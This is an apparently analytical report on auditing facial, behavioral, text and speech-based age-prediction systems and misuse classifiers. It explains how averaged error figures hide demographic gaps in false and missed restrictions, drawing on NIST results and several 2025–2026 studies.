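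NIST reports results by age, sex and region of birth, which it uses as a proxy for ethnicity. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a results page for one algorithm, lists the countries in each of the six regions. East Africa, for example, consists of Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. No region covers Latin America, the Middle East or western Europe. NIST doesn't try to measure skin tone from the photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues consider such measurement technically problematic, and they expect software to react to many other features, such as square jaws and high cheekbones. A gap between two regions is therefore not evidence about skin tone in particular.

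### Challenge 25 and the buffer

Under a rule called Challenge 25, a gate accepts anyone whose estimated age is 25 or over and requires another proof of age from everyone else. If the legal age is 18, the *buffer* is seven years.

An auditor can easily misread NIST's terms. A "false positive" is an underage person who passes, which is a missed restriction. A "false negative" is a person of legal age whose estimate falls below the pass mark. This error is a false restriction if the company then limits the person's account, but only a delay if they can show an ID immediately.

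A smaller buffer makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the legal age is 18 and the pass mark is 21. The software's errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. A 19-year-old passes if the estimate is at least two years too high, which happens about 28% of the time. A 17-year-old needs an error of at least four years, which happens about 13% of the time. In general, the share of people of a given age who pass is

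1 − Φ[(pass mark − true age − bias) / standard deviation]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and bias is the average error for the group, negative if the software reads its members as too young. Here are the results for three groups with the same standard deviation:

| | No bias | Read 1.5 years too young | Read 1.5 years too old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds who pass | 13% | 6% | 24% |
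| 19-year-olds who pass | 28% | 16% | 44% |
| 25-year-olds who fail | 13% | 24% | 6% |
| Mean absolute error | 2.8 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |

If an age gate wrongly put 100 users aged 19 from each group in teen mode, 72 would fail the selfie check in the group whose ages the software estimates without bias, compared with 84 in the group whose ages it underestimates. Underestimating ages makes more adults fail but lets fewer minors pass, so an auditor who checks only the error rate for minors could conclude that the software favors the group.

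*Mean absolute error*, the figure developers most often advertise, is the average size of the error regardless of its direction. It is the same for the last two groups, although 17-year-olds in one are about four times as likely to pass as those in the other. The unbiased group's mean absolute error is only about three months lower, a difference few people would think worth investigating.

An auditor can ask for the signed error, which shows whether the software tends to overestimate or underestimate a group's age. Hanaoka and colleagues report it for each algorithm and demographic group. But two groups with the same average signed error can still pass at different rates. If the errors average zero in both groups but have a standard deviation of two years in one and five in the other, about 2% of 17-year-olds pass in the first group and 21% in the second. To detect such gaps reliably, the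 auditor needs each group's pass and fail rates at the company's own threshold.

### Repeated attempts

Those rates also depend on how many tries a person gets. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The estimates varied considerably from day to day. They were also consistently around five years too high, and the researchers don't know why.

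Kalina's photographs therefore show both random error and error that recurs for the same person. Suppose the standard deviation of 3.5 years in the example combines 2.8 years of variation between people and 2.1 years between photographs of the same person. The squares of these two numbers add up to the square of 3.5. A 17-year-old who looks typical for that age has about a 3% chance of passing on a single try and about a 13% chance of passing at least once in five tries. For one who looks 2.8 years older, the chances are 28% and about 81%.

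Adults who look young may fail every attempt, so an audit should count people instead of attempts and follow each person until they pass or give up.

### How averages mislead in NIST's own results

The same problems appear with real software. On the application photographs, cognitec-000 and cvut-002 both had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for people aged 18 to 24, but under Challenge 25, cognitec-000 passed 2.7% of 17-year-olds and cvut-002 passed 6.4%. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that mean absolute error is not an appropriate measure for deciding whether someone is over an age limit, because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high.

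A missed restriction rate for minors can also mislead, because it depends on how old the minors are. The algorithm roc-000 passed 2% of 14-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds. Suppose 80% of the girls in a test are 17 and the rest are 14, while 80% of the boys are 14 and the rest are 17. Even if the software treated the sexes identically, about 8.6% of the girls and 3.7% of the boys would pass. Comparing groups one year of age at a time avoids this false gap.

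An overall false restriction rate can also be low because the software overestimates people's ages. NIST calculates the share of adults each algorithm challenges by giving every age from 18 to 71 equal weight. Yoti's third version, yoti-003, challenged 9.2% of adults under Challenge 25. A perfect estimator would have challenged everyone aged 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 ages, or 13%. Yoti's figure is lower partly because the software judged some adults under 25 to be 25 or older. Raising the pass mark from 25 to 31 would have increased Yoti's figure to 21.6% and cut the weighted share of minors who passed from 1.6% to 0.1%.

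An auditor needs separate failure rates for adults below and above the pass mark. The rule is designed to reject most adults below the mark, but a 35-year-old who fails does so because the software misjudged their age, and a gap between groups at that age is harder for the company to explain.

### Gaps by sex and region

The table shows the share of 17-year-olds who passed under Challenge 25 in the August 2025 results, using the application photographs. Each pass is a missed restriction.

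| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| innovatrics-001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| yoti-003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| dermalog-002 | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

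A girl born in East Africa was about 40 times as likely to pass innovatrics-001 as a boy born in East Asia. Yet this algorithm's mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24 was 2.3 years, one of the lowest on these photographs. A company that chose it for its low average error would have protected some 17-year-olds far better than others.

Hanaoka and colleagues combined ages 14 to 17 and found that girls were more likely than boys to pass with 30 of the 33 algorithms, though the samples were not balanced by age. Regional differences are less consistent across algorithms. Dermalog-002 missed girls from Eastern Europe most often, while the other algorithms in the table did comparatively well with them. An auditor can't assume that software fails for the same groups as its competitors. Some differences in the table are too small to trust, since many of the rates are based on few errors. For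 yoti-003, the rate for East African boys was 1.2%, plus or minus 0.9 points.

In the 2024 results, neurotechnology-000 had the widest gap, passing 6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. The developer's next version cut the West African rate to 10% and the East African rate from 76% to 12%. But it still passed about the same share of boys born in East Asia, 37%, which made them the group with the highest error rate. A company that updates its software needs to check every group again, including those that had not complained.

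NIST summarizes the differences between regions with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the rates are equal and rises with inequality. The coefficient is useful only alongside the rates, because it doesn't show how high they are. For 17-year-old boys, hzailu-001 scored 0.15 and regula-000 scored 0.66. Although its rates were more equal, hzailu-001 passed between 34% and 68% of the boys in every region, while regula-000 never passed more than about 3%.

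### Results from 2026

NIST last updated its results on July 29, 2026, according to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, published in May, is the clearest published summary of this year's figures. It reported that both average errors and demographic gaps were shrinking among the newest algorithms. Innovatrics, for example, had cut its mean absolute error to under 3.5 years for both men and women born in East Africa.

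A new version of Dermalog's algorithm had the lowest false positive rate under Challenge 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. That figure isn't comparable with the August 2025 results, in which several algorithms already had weighted rates below 1%, because the two calculations evidently cover different ages or weight them differently.

Large differences remain between the sexes. Entrust's Onfido algorithm had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. These were the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded, but the software still wrongly judged men to be too young about twice as often as women. Together with the higher pass rates for girls in the earlier results, this suggests that some software estimates higher ages for female faces. If so, girls get through more often than boys, and men have to prove their age more often than women.

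An algorithm can also have a low average error but do less well at deciding who passes an age check. In February, Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark Shufti makes debut* reported that ROC's software was off by an average of 2.5 years for men born in West Africa and was among the ten best on average error for almost every other group. But it ranked 25th on false positives among people aged 17 to 22, the ages at which an age check for adults most needs to be accurate.

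Singal's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (2026) reports that rankings across NIST's evaluation shift with the threshold, the weight given to each age, image resolution and demographic group. When a company says that its supplier came first in NIST's tests, an auditor should ask which table that ranking comes from. NIST publishes a page for every version of every algorithm, with error rates by sex and region, so the auditor can look up the version the company runs.

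### A small average error and many rejections

An age estimator with a low average error can still misjudge many people at a cut-off. The software that Athar and colleagues built for India's national identity program has a mean absolute error of 2.94 years, which is good by NIST's standards. One of its uses is to check whether people who claim to be 60 or over, and so qualify for a pension, look that old. With the cut-off at exactly 60, the software judged 21.4% of the people recorded as 60 or over to be under 60.

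It made the opposite mistake with only 2.6% of people under 60. One likely reason is that the test included everyone from infants upward, so many of the people under 60 were, like a 30-year-old, far too young to be mistaken for 60. The oldest people in the data were 75, so everyone entitled to a pension was fairly close to the cut-off. The average error was also larger at around that age, at 3.76 years, and an estimate just over a year too low is enough to fail someone who has just turned 61.

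Allowing a margin of six years on either side reduced the rejections to 3.6%. Most of the improvement came from sending close cases to staff, who checked documents, instead of letting the software decide. A company that restricted people based on the estimate alone would have the full 21.4% rejection rate.

At the threshold of 18, the software judged only 2.35% of adults to be minors. This figure is low mainly because it includes people in their forties and fifties, and Athar and colleagues acknowledge that the rates would be higher among people close to the threshold. They also found a larger average error for women (3.10 years) than for men (2.79 years), with the greatest difference between the ages of 15 and 20. That is a reason to measure decisions at 18 separately for each sex, because the average errors don't show which sex the software rejects more often.

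### The Australian trial

Before banning under-16s from holding social media accounts in December 2025, the Australian government commissioned the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, to run a trial of age assurance products. In preliminary findings published in June 2025, the company acknowledged that developers had too little training data on Indigenous Australians but reported no substantial difference in outcomes for them. In its more guarded final report a few months later, it concluded that most systems performed consistently across groups, but that some were less accurate for older adults, for non-Caucasian users, and for women and girls close to the age threshold.

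ABC News reported in June 2025 that face scans had estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT University, called that accuracy quite low. According to Rijo, the British regulator Ofcom found that current methods separate adults from minors reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

The findings by group give an auditor little to rely on. "Most systems" is a count of products, so if a large platform buys one of the others, most of the country's users could face an inconsistent system. The exceptions in the final report also matter more than its wording suggests, because differences in accuracy at the threshold affect who gets an account. The finding of no substantial difference for Indigenous Australians is informative only if the trial included enough of them to detect one. An Australian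 company would do better to test its own product on a sample recruited with Indigenous organizations and publish the pass rates at 15 and 16.

### Makeup and facial hair

The same change in appearance can affect groups differently. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) digitally added makeup or facial hair to photographs of young children. They then counted the children whom a model had correctly judged to be under 13 before the change but judged to be 13 or older after it.

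Averaged across seven models, eye makeup had this effect on 4.8% of girls and 2.4% of boys, and lipstick on 10.2% of girls and 7.8% of boys. Simulated stubble had the same effect on 24.0% of Indian children and 23.7% of Black children, compared with 17.7% of white and 13.9% of East Asian children. The effect of facial hair differed little by sex. The group averages have no margins of error, so the ranking of groups with similar averages may not mean much.

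These are missed restrictions, and the children in the photographs were far younger than most people near an adult threshold. The study doesn't show what happens to adults. But if software has learned to treat makeup and beards as signs of adulthood, it may give lower age estimates for adults without either, including women who wear no makeup for religious reasons and men who can't grow a beard. An auditor could test this by comparing the software's estimates for photographs of the same adults with and without makeup, or before and after shaving.

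### People whom the tests leave out

NIST does not report results by disability or gender identity. The closest it comes is eyeglasses, which increased the errors of four of the six algorithms in 2024. The application photographs behind the table of 17-year-olds show people without their glasses, so the error rates in that table may not hold for people who keep their glasses on.

For people with facial differences, such as burns, facial paralysis or a cleft lip, the first risk is that the software returns no estimate. Most of the algorithms that Hanaoka and colleagues tested could process nearly every photograph, but jumio-000 failed on 4.3% of the border photographs of people aged 18 to 24. Mean absolute error covers only the photographs that produced an estimate, so these failures don't make it any worse. For an adult trying to leave teen mode, no estimate is as bad as a wrong one, and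 an audit should count both as false restrictions. (Difficulty positioning a face for the camera is a separate problem, which stored photographs can't reveal.)

Some medical conditions change how old a person looks. An adult with untreated growth hormone deficiency can look much younger than they are, while lipodystrophy, a loss of body fat that can hollow the face, can make a teenager look older. Nobody appears to have published pass rates for people with these conditions, but the effect could be large. In the earlier example, with a pass mark of 21, about 0.5% of 30-year-olds would fail. If a condition lowered the software's age estimates by 12 years, about 80% of 30-year-olds with it would fail. A buffer chosen to keep out teenagers would then restrict these adults well into their thirties.

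The evidence on transgender users is just as limited. Hormone treatment can alter facial hair, skin and the distribution of fat, and a transgender man in the first months of testosterone treatment may look like a teenage boy. Software that errs in different directions for men and women might also give unexpected estimates for a face with features of both. None of this establishes whether the software tends to overestimate or underestimate transgender users' ages. The Indian test set included too few transgender people to answer that, and NIST's records include at most a person's sex, so they wouldn't identify transgender people.

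An auditor can look for all of these groups among older adults who fail, because ordinary 30-year-olds rarely do. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has a condition that causes 80% of people with it to fail at age 30. Out of 100,000 adults of that age, about 80 with the condition would fail, along with about 500 without it, so roughly one in seven of those who failed would have the condition. The auditor could invite those who failed to talk and let them choose what to disclose. This would reach the affected people far faster than a random sample of users.

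## Auditing age prediction from behavior, writing and speech

Nobody tests age prediction from behavior the way NIST tests facial analysis software, because no institute holds the chat histories of millions of people whose ages it knows. The public evidence comes from small studies, and in most of them researchers asked general-purpose language models to guess a person's age. Auditors can use these studies to decide which mistakes to look for, but not to estimate how often a company's own classifier makes them.

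### The nurse on night shifts

Suppose that everything else about an account puts the odds that its holder is a minor at 1 to 10, which is a probability of 9%. The gate restricts anyone above 20%. The account is often active late at night, and this pattern is three times as common among teenagers as among adults. Evidence of this kind multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of minors with the pattern / share of adults with the pattern)

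The odds rise to 3 to 10, which is a probability of 23%, and the gate restricts the account.

If the account belongs to a nurse who works nights, the multiplication was a mistake. People who work nights are active at night whatever their age, so among them the pattern is no evidence of youth. The right multiplier is 1, and the probability should have stayed at 9%. (A gate that knew about the job should go lower still, since few minors work nights.)

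The table shows 11,000 imaginary accounts for which the other evidence is the same. None of the minors works nights.

| | Accounts | Active late at night, so restricted | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Adults who work nights | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Other adults | 9,500 | 550 | 5.8% |

Of the 1,300 restricted users, 300 are minors, which matches the 23% that the score predicted. A company that checked calibration across all its users would find nothing wrong. But night workers make up 45% of the adults whom the gate wrongly restricts, though they are only 5% of all adult users.

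The error grows when several signals have the same cause. Night work might also lead the nurse to use ChatGPT in short bursts during breaks. If that habit is also three times as common among teenagers and the gate treats it as separate evidence, the odds rise to 9 to 10, a probability of 47%. A classifier can learn that the two habits go together in night workers, but only if its training data include enough night workers whose ages are labeled correctly.

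Other signals can fail in the same way. For example, a math teacher may ask about school algebra. Children misspell more words than adults do, but many dyslexic people misspell words all their lives, and a Brazilian engineer may make mistakes in English that have nothing to do with age. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment of how services check age, reports that TikTok looks for references to upcoming birthdays. This signal could also flag a mother who mentions her daughter's 13th birthday while planning the party.

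If minors open new accounts more often than adults do, a classifier may treat a new account as evidence that the user is a minor, making it more likely to misclassify an adult immigrant who has just signed up. A new account also provides little other evidence to outweigh that signal. Until the account has more history, the company's default decides how it treats the user. Rescorla and colleagues point out that treating new users as adults temporarily gives minors an adult experience, while treating them as minors temporarily gives adults a minor's experience. YouTube initially treats people who say they are 18 or over as adults.

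Shared accounts are even harder to audit, because an account used by both an adult and a child may have no single correct age. Suppose a father plans meals on the family's only tablet, and his son does homework on the same account. If the gate restricts the account, it wrongly restricts the father, and if it doesn't, it misses the son. Families share devices partly to save money, so poorer adults may be wrongly restricted more often. An auditor should count shared accounts separately, because if a test assigns each account one true age, whether the gate's decision counts as an error depends on whose name is on the account.

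### Five chatbots and a child's spelling

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) is the most detailed public test of whether chatbots can tell a child from an adult by text alone. Researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. They wrote messages in the voices of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, teenagers and adults. Some of the children's messages stated an age, birth date or school grade. Others only implied the child's age, through arithmetic problems or television shows suited to it.

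In most experiments, a script sent one such message, asked the chatbot to guess the user's age, and then asked for a short poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still respond. In the rest, it sent a series of messages in a single chat and asked for a new guess after each one. A guess counted as correct if it fell in the right age band: under 13, 13 to 17, or 18 and over.

| | One message per chat | A series in one chat |
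|---|---|---|
| Child states an age | 93% | 99% |
| Child implies an age | 19% | 42% after the last implied clue |
| Teenager implies an age | 78% | 87% |
| Adult implies an age | 79% | 99% |

None of the chatbots ended a chat with a child, even after correctly guessing the user's age. ChatGPT once calculated from a birth date that a user was 5, then said 16 when asked the user's age. These chats took place without an account, so they don't test the age prediction that OpenAI applies to accounts. The products have also changed since.

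The 21% error rate for individual adult messages includes refusals to guess, so it isn't a false restriction rate either. Refusals also lowered the scores for children, because the chatbots gave an age without refusing for only about half of the messages that implied a young child.

How the study handled spelling matters most for adults. To make the children's messages realistic, the researchers rewrote them to match how children write at each age. The 5-year-old writes "i lik pepa pig", the 7-year-old misspells a few words, the 9-year-old mostly leaves out capitals, and the 11-year-old writes standard English. With a single implied clue, the chatbots recognized a child 50% of the time at age 5, 16% at age 7, 6% at age 9 and 3% at age 11. Accuracy fell as the spelling improved, but the topics also became more mature, so the figures don't show how much of the drop was due to spelling.

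In another part of the study, the researchers built their own gate by instructing a Gemini model to end a chat if it was extremely confident that the user was under 13. They told it not to rely on just a few implied clues. Given a single implied clue, it still ended 6 of 72 chats. All 6 were among the 18 chats with the supposed 5-year-old, and each ended after one misspelled message. The researchers attribute this to the writing style.

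All the adult messages used standard spelling, so nobody knows what the gate would have done with a dyslexic father who asked about *Peppa Pig* for his child and misspelled the show's name. The gate could treat both the topic and the misspelling as signs that he is 5. The result makes this error plausible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

### A formal teenager and a casual adult

Writing style can make a person seem older or younger than they are. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six language models to match three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with the writers' ages and genders. The students were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally that happiness "has numerous interpretations" and that he was unsure whether he was happy. The 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets and made a grammatical mistake.

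| Model | Assigned the 17-year-old's answer to an adult |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% |

Random matching would be wrong 67% of the time. For an age gate, labeling the teenager's answer as an adult's is a missed restriction. Each model had to use every label once, so whenever it attributed the teenager's answer to an adult, it also attributed an adult's answer to the teenager. Every missed restriction therefore came with a false one. A real gate judges each user separately and could label all three writers as adults.

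When Lee removed the labels and asked for an age, the models did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an age close to 17 in 33% of trials and Claude Fable 5 in 26%, while three of the models never did. Ruling out two other writers had made the matching task easier, but a gate has no list of candidates to narrow down.

The wording of the prompt also changed the results. Across all three answers, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time when told nothing about their source, but 69% when told they came from a community-college biology final. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol that people may adapt their style to their audience raised its accuracy from 63% to 84%, but the same sentence had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. An auditor therefore has to test a gate with the company's exact prompt.

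In this study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. A company that sent only the uncertain cases to an ID check would therefore have missed many of their mistakes.

Lee presents the work as a case study, chosen because the youngest writer sounded the oldest. The more than 1,000 sessions provide a lot of evidence about how six models read three texts, but very little about teenagers in general. None of the answers was chosen to represent second-language or dyslexic writers.

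### AI-text detectors and second-language writers

Better evidence that software can misclassify second-language writing comes from a study that didn't concern age. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven programs meant to detect AI-written text. On average, the programs wrongly flagged about 61% of 91 essays from an English test for foreign students, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders.

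Many of these detectors relied on how predictable each word was, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%. When they simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from about 5% to more than half. These experiments are the strongest part of the study, because the original comparison could not isolate the cause. The two sets of essays differed in topic and in the writers' ages as well as in language background.

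The result does not hold for every detector, although it is often cited as if it did. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, built detectors using a large, carefully sampled set of essays from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Their detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The high error rate for second-language writers evidently came from how particular detectors worked and what their developers had trained them on.

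An age gate might penalize simple vocabulary in the same way, or its developer might have prevented this by training it on data from adults using a second language. An auditor can't tell which from the 61% figure and should not use it to estimate a gate's error rate.

### Speech and the missing answers

General-purpose models are unreliable at judging age from voice. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of American children aged between 5 and about 11 to audio-capable language models. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of valid responses, depending on the model and the recordings. The researchers call these errors false positives, but for an age gate they are missed restrictions.

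The models were already fairly old, and OpenAI has retired the one with the highest rate, GPT-4o Audio Preview. That model's results on 6-second clips still show how missing answers can complicate any audit. The researchers asked it 750 times whether a child was over 13. Their published percentages imply about 110 wrong answers, 149 correct ones and 491 attempts with no usable answer, many because of limits on how fast the researchers could send requests.

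| Treatment of the 491 missing answers | Calculation | Missed restriction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 110 of 259 | 42.5% |
| Treat the speaker as a child | 110 of 750 | 14.7% |
| Treat the speaker as an adult | 601 of 750 | 80.1% |

Every row uses the same model and recordings. A company could truthfully quote the lowest figure if its product treated users as children whenever the model gave no answer, but that policy would also restrict every adult in that group.

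Stewart and colleagues tested no adults, so they could not measure false restrictions. In a hypothetical example, a speech model gives no answer for 2% of adults who speak fluently and 20% of adults who stammer. It wrongly judges 3% of the remaining adults in each group to be minors. If the company treats missing answers as children, the false restriction rates are about 5% and 22%. An auditor who leaves out the missing answers would find a rate of 3% in both groups.

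OpenAI's replacement model, gpt-audio, refused all 924 times the researchers asked whether a speaker was over 13. A product that treated a speaker as a child whenever the model refused would have missed none of the children in this test, but it would also have restricted every adult if the model refused to judge adults too.

Software faults can look like model errors. An early version of a Google programming library garbled recordings before they reached Gemini, which estimated an average age of 36.8 for children whose average age was 7.4. The responses were well formed and even described the resonance of mature voices. After the researchers updated the library, the estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7. An auditor who finds a gap in error rates between accents or devices should first confirm that the model received audio of equal quality for each.

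The study also compared recordings with transcripts of the same speech. From transcripts, Gemini and GPT-4o judged more than half of a group of 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13. From the audio, the rates were 11.6% and 2.5%. The sound of a young voice helped the models recognize children, so they may also mistake adults for minors if their voices sound young, perhaps because of a hormonal condition. Nobody appears to have published false restriction rates for such adults. Rescorla and colleagues found little independent research on voice-based age estimation, and the results they cite from one developer, Privately, are for cases far from the threshold, such as recognizing 13- and 14-year-olds as minors.

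One proposed fix, which needs the same scrutiny, is to accept speakers as over 13 only when a model both classifies them as over 13 and estimates their age as at least 13. This would lower the audio error rate to below 3% in 10 of 12 tests. But requiring a second answer can never reduce the number of older users wrongly restricted, and it will usually increase it.

### A measured gap between women and men

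Error rates by group do exist for an age check that uses movement. Gharib, Cascone and Zizi (2026), in *A-GE*, estimate whether people are old enough from the tiny movements of the phone in their hands. The researchers work for the company that developed the system. They report accuracy of up to 93.8% at a threshold of 16, and separate results for 32 people in each combination of sex and age class:

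| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Old enough, but the software said no | 8 of 32 (25%) | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| Too young, but the software said yes | 1 of 32 (3%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |
| Correct overall | 86% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely differs by sex, but among users who were old enough, women and girls were falsely restricted more than twice as often as men and boys. The software also correctly restricted a larger share of the girls who were too young than of the boys, so it may have estimated female users to be younger. The samples are too small to establish this, and the 95% interval for the gap in false restrictions runs from slightly below zero to about 34 percentage points.

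The researchers could have measured that gap more precisely with their full test group, which included 100 women and girls and 186 men and boys aged 16 or over. They cut each group to 32 because they had only 32 girls under 16 and wanted equal numbers, but they didn't need equal numbers to measure the false restriction rate. With all 286 people, a gap of this size would probably have been clear.

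Gharib and colleagues recorded sex, age and dominant hand, but not disability. Their system uses movements that may include the hand's slight natural tremor, so an adult with Parkinson's disease could get a misleading result. They might also get no result at all, because the software rejects recordings with too much abrupt movement.

### Changing one feature of a text

The surest way to find out whether a signal misleads a gate is to change that signal and nothing else. The library of messages behind *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* is a good starting point because it includes each child's message in both standard and childlike spelling. An auditor could add adult topics, as in this example, where the misspelled investment question is invented:

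| | Standard spelling | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Children's topic | I like "Peppa Pig." | i lik pepa pig |
| Adult topic | How can I diversify my investment portfolio? | how can i diversifi my investmint portfolo? |

If the score rises from left to right in both rows, spelling has an effect of its own. If it rises only in the top row, spelling matters only when the topic is also childlike, so the dyslexic father would be at risk but a dyslexic investor would not.

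Invented mistakes are a weak substitute for real ones, which occur alongside other features of a person's writing. A dyslexic lawyer's misspellings appear in long sentences about contracts, and a Korean speaker may leave out articles but spell every word correctly. Auditors get a better test by starting with messages from consenting adults in each group and having an editor correct only the feature being tested. The original and corrected versions then have the same writer, topic and meaning.

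Suppose 500 dyslexic adults each supply one message. The gate restricts 35 of them based on their original messages and 10 based on the same messages with the spelling corrected. Eight are restricted both times, 27 only with their own spelling and 2 only with the corrected spelling. If spelling had no effect, the 29 decisions that changed should divide about evenly, and a split as uneven as 27 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 audits. Spelling therefore adds about 5 percentage points to this group's false restriction rate.

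An auditor who found no effect would still have to consider everything the editor didn't change. Dyslexic adults might write shorter messages or dictate them, and either could affect the gate's decision. Testing a single message also provides little evidence about a gate that scores a whole account. Only the company can rescore entire histories with the spelling corrected.

### Following people through a change of shift

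Auditing behavioral signals requires real users, such as a consenting panel of adults who report what their account settings show. Nurses who rotate between day and night shifts are especially useful, because auditors can compare the same person's results on both schedules. If the gate restricts 2% of a panel after a month of day shifts and 8% of the same people after a month of night shifts, differences in personality or profession can't explain the rise. Half the panel should start with night shifts, in case the gate becomes stricter for everyone during the study.

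The auditor has to keep checking participants' accounts, because OpenAI can move an adult's account to the teen version later. Participants also have to put off verifying their age, because verification would end the predictions. The auditor is asking them to stay in the teen version if the gate puts them there, so they should be paid and free to leave at any time.

### Removing one signal at a time

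The company can run a more revealing test by hiding one signal from the classifier and scoring the same accounts again. The results below are invented:

| Signals | Night workers wrongly restricted | Other adults wrongly restricted | Minors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| No times of day, same threshold | 4% | 2.5% | 20% |
| No times of day, lower threshold | 6% | 5% | 12% |

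The second row exaggerates the benefit, because the gate has also become more lenient with minors. Lowering the threshold until it again misses 12% of them makes the comparison fair. The gap between the two groups of adults then shrinks from nine points to one, so times of day caused most of it. (The test also reveals the price, which is more wrongful restrictions among other adults.)

An auditor can measure how much the current classifier depends on users' hours by replacing everyone's hours with the same typical value. To see what would happen if the company dropped the signal for good, the auditor can train a new classifier without the hours. That classifier might learn to recognize night work from something else, such as short sessions during breaks, and the gap would then return.

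If two signals, such as late hours and short sessions, each lead the classifier to the same mistake, removing only one may change little. An auditor should therefore also remove both together before concluding that neither matters.

### Which gaps researchers have measured

| Possible cause of error | Evidence so far | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Late hours, schoolwork topics, new or shared accounts | Companies' descriptions of their signals | Any effect on adults' restriction rates |
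| Childlike spelling | One experimental gate ended 6 of 18 chats after a single misspelled message | Its effect on dyslexic and second-language adults |
| Formal or casual style | Six models' readings of three texts | Rates among teenagers and adults generally |
| Speech | Error rates for children under 13 | Every error rate for adults |
| Hand movement | A difference between the sexes in a small test by the developer | Whether the difference is real, and any effect of disability |

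These gaps in what researchers know about age prediction from behavior are no reason to assume that a company's gate is fair. The complaints about ChatGPT that TechRadar reported can't fill these gaps because they don't show which groups the errors affected most.

No company appears to have published how often its deployed age-prediction system wrongly restricts users in different groups. Rescorla and colleagues surveyed the behavioral systems of seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Roblox, and could rate their accuracy only as "Unknown". They conclude that reliable figures would require companies either to share their data and algorithms with evaluators or to test their own systems and submit to an independent audit.

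In 2022, Meta said that before using its age classifier in a new country, it checked accuracy for different groups, including people who had joined recently and had little history, but it published no results. Its reviewers established people's ages from posts such as birthday messages, so the check was a weak measure of accuracy for users who never post about their age. Meta was also testing models that predicted age from writing style, and it acknowledged that collecting enough reviewed examples in a new language could take years.

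## Auditing misuse and content classifiers

A misuse classifier flags individual requests, but when a company counts each user's flagged requests, the flags can also affect which users it restricts. A security engineer whose work repeatedly triggers OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards can get slower answers, a less capable model or a suspension. An auditor therefore has to measure errors per person as well as per request, because a tiny gap between groups in the error rate per request can become a large gap in the share of people restricted.

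### From flagged requests to restricted accounts

The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone trying to fix the software or someone trying to attack it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why restrictions on cybersecurity requests have often hindered legitimate work. In the February announcement, OpenAI warned that its classifiers might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them.

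What users see depends on the product and has changed over the year. In June, OpenAI described a notice in Codex, its coding agent, that a request needed additional safety checks. The user could wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. If OpenAI then withheld the answer, the user saw "This content can't be shown." Many recent requests that looked risky could also trigger checks on every request from the account, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI has since revised the page, so an auditor should ask whether these account-wide checks still apply.

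According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who build on its most cyber-capable models can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. The suspension lasts seven days unless an appeal succeeds sooner. If the developer sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can suspend a single user after a human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organization may lose access. OpenAI acknowledges that it may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

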